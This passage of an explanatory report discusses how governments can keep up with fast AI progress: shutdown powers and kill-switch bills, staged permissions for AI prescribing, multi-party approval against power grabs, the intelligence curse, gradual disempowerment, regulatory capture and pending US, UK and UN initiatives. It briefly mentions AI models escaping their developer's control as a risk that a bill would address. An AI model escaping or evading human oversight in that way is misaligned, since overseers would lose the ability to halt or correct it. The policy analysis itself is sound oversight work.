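Technology could speed up while people do not. The paper therefore suggests a second comparison, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Fixed schedules would make this worse. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a president's four-year term would cover 40 years' worth of new technology at today's pace. The ten months between the UN's first dialogue on AI, held in July 2026, and the next, scheduled for May 2027, would cover more than eight years' worth. Some agencies would face a smaller increase, since drugs that still needed long trials would reach regulators more slowly than new software or weapons.

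### Deciding sooner

Governments can make some decisions before they become urgent. They could agree now what evidence would justify halting an AI model, who would give the order and who could overrule it. Drexler adds that officials can prepare plans their leaders don't yet want, so the plans are ready if a crisis changes the leaders' minds. Governments can also prepare the means to halt a model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of shutting it down.

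A rule written in advance can miss a danger that emerges later. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the US government block a model only for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from the developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would not cover a model that threatened a different kind of disaster.

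AI advisers could shorten the analysis behind a decision. Suppose a decision takes 13 days, nine for gathering and analysing information and four for people to argue and agree. If AI made the gathering and analysis instant, the decision would still take four days, about three times the 31 hours available. The Forethought paper recommends that governments build and test such advisers early, and remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI. Officials who regulate AI companies would then rely on those companies' products for advice, so they would need AI advisers from more than one company.

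### Permission that widens in stages

An authority can give an AI more freedom gradually, as evidence comes in, instead of deciding once whether to trust it. For example, a health authority could let an AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels without a doctor's visit. A doctor would approve each prescription before it was issued for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they were issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

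The rule for rare side effects, given in the section on clinical trials, shows how much the doctor can learn from each stage. If she finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and after 500 clean cases it could still be about 0.6 per cent. The weekly sample is a weaker check. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, makes a mistake with 1 per cent of them, and the doctor looks at 20 cases. She has an 18 per cent chance of seeing a mistake in a given week and an 87 per cent chance over ten weeks, by which time about 100 patients will have received the wrong treatment.

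The stages also depend on the number of patients, not on time. At 1,000 patients a week, the AI would pass the 500th in under four days, before anyone could notice a reaction that takes a month to appear. A minimum time for each stage would fix that. The authority also needs a rule for reducing the AI's freedom, such as returning to full review after two serious mistakes.

This method suits acne treatment because there are many similar cases and most mistakes do little lasting harm. Governments could use it for tax queries or building permits, but not for a peace treaty or the release of the mosquitoes, which happen once and may be impossible to reverse.

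### Power in few hands

An institution that could allocate computing power and stop its rivals' projects would be very useful to someone planning to seize power. If obedient AI replaced soldiers and officials, a president or the head of an AI company might need only a few accomplices to do so.

The Forethought paper proposes spreading data centres and the production of essential chip components across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many groups. Another safeguard is to require permission from several parties, which Drexler lists among his methods for controlling access to information. Suppose each of five officials has a 10 per cent chance of secretly supporting a plot. If one official's approval is enough to use a military AI, there is a 41 per cent chance that the plotters can get it. If three must approve, the chance falls below 1 per cent. But this assumes that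 the officials are independent. If they all follow advice from the same AI, whoever controls that AI may control all five votes.

Companies can also refuse to help. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Punishing companies for refusing removes one of the obstacles to misuse, though one can argue that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how to defend a country.

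The power to halt AI can itself be misused. According to CNA, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, suggests that even people who take safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers, because a president who disliked a company could easily abuse them (quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic's draft would require the Department of Commerce to ask a federal judge to halt a model, which would make abuse harder but delay the halt. A law could allow an immediate halt that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it.

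### The intelligence curse

Power could also shift without anyone seizing it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Some states rich in natural resources neglect their citizens because the state's money comes from selling those resources rather than from taxing people's work. If AI did nearly all the work, every government and company could be in a similar position.

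Suppose a government spends $20 billion a year on schools, and better-educated workers later pay an extra $30 billion in tax. Even a ruler who cares only about revenue will keep the schools open. If AI takes most of the jobs and the extra tax falls to $3 billion, the same ruler can save $17 billion by closing them. Workers would also lose the power to strike, since nobody would need them to come back.

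Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to replace people at higher and higher levels. They do not consider this outcome inevitable, and propose three remedies: protecting the world against AI catastrophes, so that fear of them does not become a reason to centralise control; putting AI in ordinary people's hands; and making institutions more democratic. In the short term, they want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

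Their account of companies shows why that last remedy is difficult. They imagine an AI that does better work when people stop interrupting it, and competitors that would drive any firm that kept its staff out of business. Competition would then discourage firms from using AI that merely assists people, so governments might have to subsidise it. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would replace lost wages, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could take the shares back.

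The comparison with oil also offers some hope. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. Its voters can remove a government that closes schools, even if that government doesn't need their taxes. This suggests that strong democratic institutions can resist the curse if people build them first. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its example doesn't show whether such institutions would hold in a country that didn't. The curse also depends on machines doing nearly everything. If people remain essential to some tasks for decades, as Jones and Tonetti expect, they will keep some bargaining power.

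### Losing influence gradually

Drago and Laine warn that powerful people could stop needing everyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the powerful could lose control, without a coup or an AI rebellion. Economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, officials, soldiers, artists and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. Each replacement can make sense by itself and make the next one easier. For example, companies that earn more by using AI can spend more on lobbying governments to allow more of it.

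Suppose an official has eight hours a day to approve decisions that AI has prepared. She has almost five minutes for each if there are 100, but only 29 seconds if there are 1,000. She still signs every one, so legally a human decides, but in practice she has time only to agree.

People could notice a gradual loss of influence and reverse it, and AI could help by finding the decisions that most need their attention. An agency could also test an official's review by slipping deliberate errors into her cases. Catching nine in ten would show that her review is a real check. If she catches only one in ten, the agency should give her fewer cases or stop calling it human control. Competition discourages such measures, because a country that insists on careful human review may fall behind one that doesn't. The paper's case rests mostly on reasoning about how institutions behave, and it is hard to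 test because a gradual loss of influence has no obvious start.

### Captured or overwhelmed agencies

Economists call an agency "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. This can happen without bribery if the industry supplies the agency's money, experts and information. AI regulators are likely to depend on companies for all three.

Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who hoped to keep a client would still have a reason to be lenient. The regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators and collecting the fees itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House AI task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so developers may start choosing their own auditors before Congress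 passes any law.

Some safety advocates were angry that a company had drafted such a bill. thezvi accused Anthropic of protecting its business at the expense of safety, partly because the draft would override some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that lawmakers had wanted to see its published ideas in the form of a bill, and that the company would revise the wording on state laws (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Companies know things that lawmakers need, so some involvement is unavoidable. Lawmakers proposed stronger bills within two months, so the draft did not limit what Congress would consider.

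An honest agency can still have too much to do. The American centre that tests AI models receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The largest technology companies invested 40,000 times the American centre's budget in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but sees new models only because companies agree to show them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute has since begun testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

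Legislatures can be overwhelmed too. A bipartisan AI package would have gone to as many as eight committees of the House of Representatives if it had been introduced as a single bill. Its authors split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A single committee for AI might be faster. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders, wanting to protect their own jurisdiction, were lobbying against one.

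### What governments are building

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies for AI in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write one report a year, and a dialogue between governments and others that meets for up to two days a year. Neither can deal with military AI, and the panel cannot tell governments what to do. The panel's first report, in July 2026, warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel also found more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, but people have rarely tested whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

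Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, accepts that the world can't wait for the summit to act. Trump has rejected international guardrails, so the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, may not sign.

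In the United States, Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on advanced AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could have models tested and block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest, requiring companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. A fourth bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, would forbid superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It defines superintelligence to include AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so it would also forbid what Amodei calls powerful AI.

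| Initiative | Stage in early December 2026 | Jobs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | First report published | Checking evidence about AI |
| UN dialogue | Next meeting in May 2027 | Discussing the agenda and how to share access to AI |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Checking models; keeping the ability to halt them |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER | Before Congress | Checking models; forbidding or halting them |
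| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before Congress | Forbidding and halting |

Most of these initiatives are meant to prevent harm. None would decide how to divide computing power between, say, malaria and fusion research, or give the public a regular chance to change that decision. Starting with harm prevention is reasonable because people who disagree about goals can still agree that they don't want a catastrophe.

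The few international texts that mention goals mostly name broad ones. The Manchester Compact refers to AI "built for science and medicine". *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) emphasizes productivity, industry and economic growth. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity is political even when scientists do it. McNeil also argues that the UN has treated the spread of AI as inevitable instead of asking whether countries should adopt it.

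The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first dialogue on governing AI. Governments gave top priority to building up countries' own AI capacity, while most other groups prioritized safety most. The chairs of the second dialogue must now seek "common understandings on priority areas" for how to govern AI, not for which problems it should solve.
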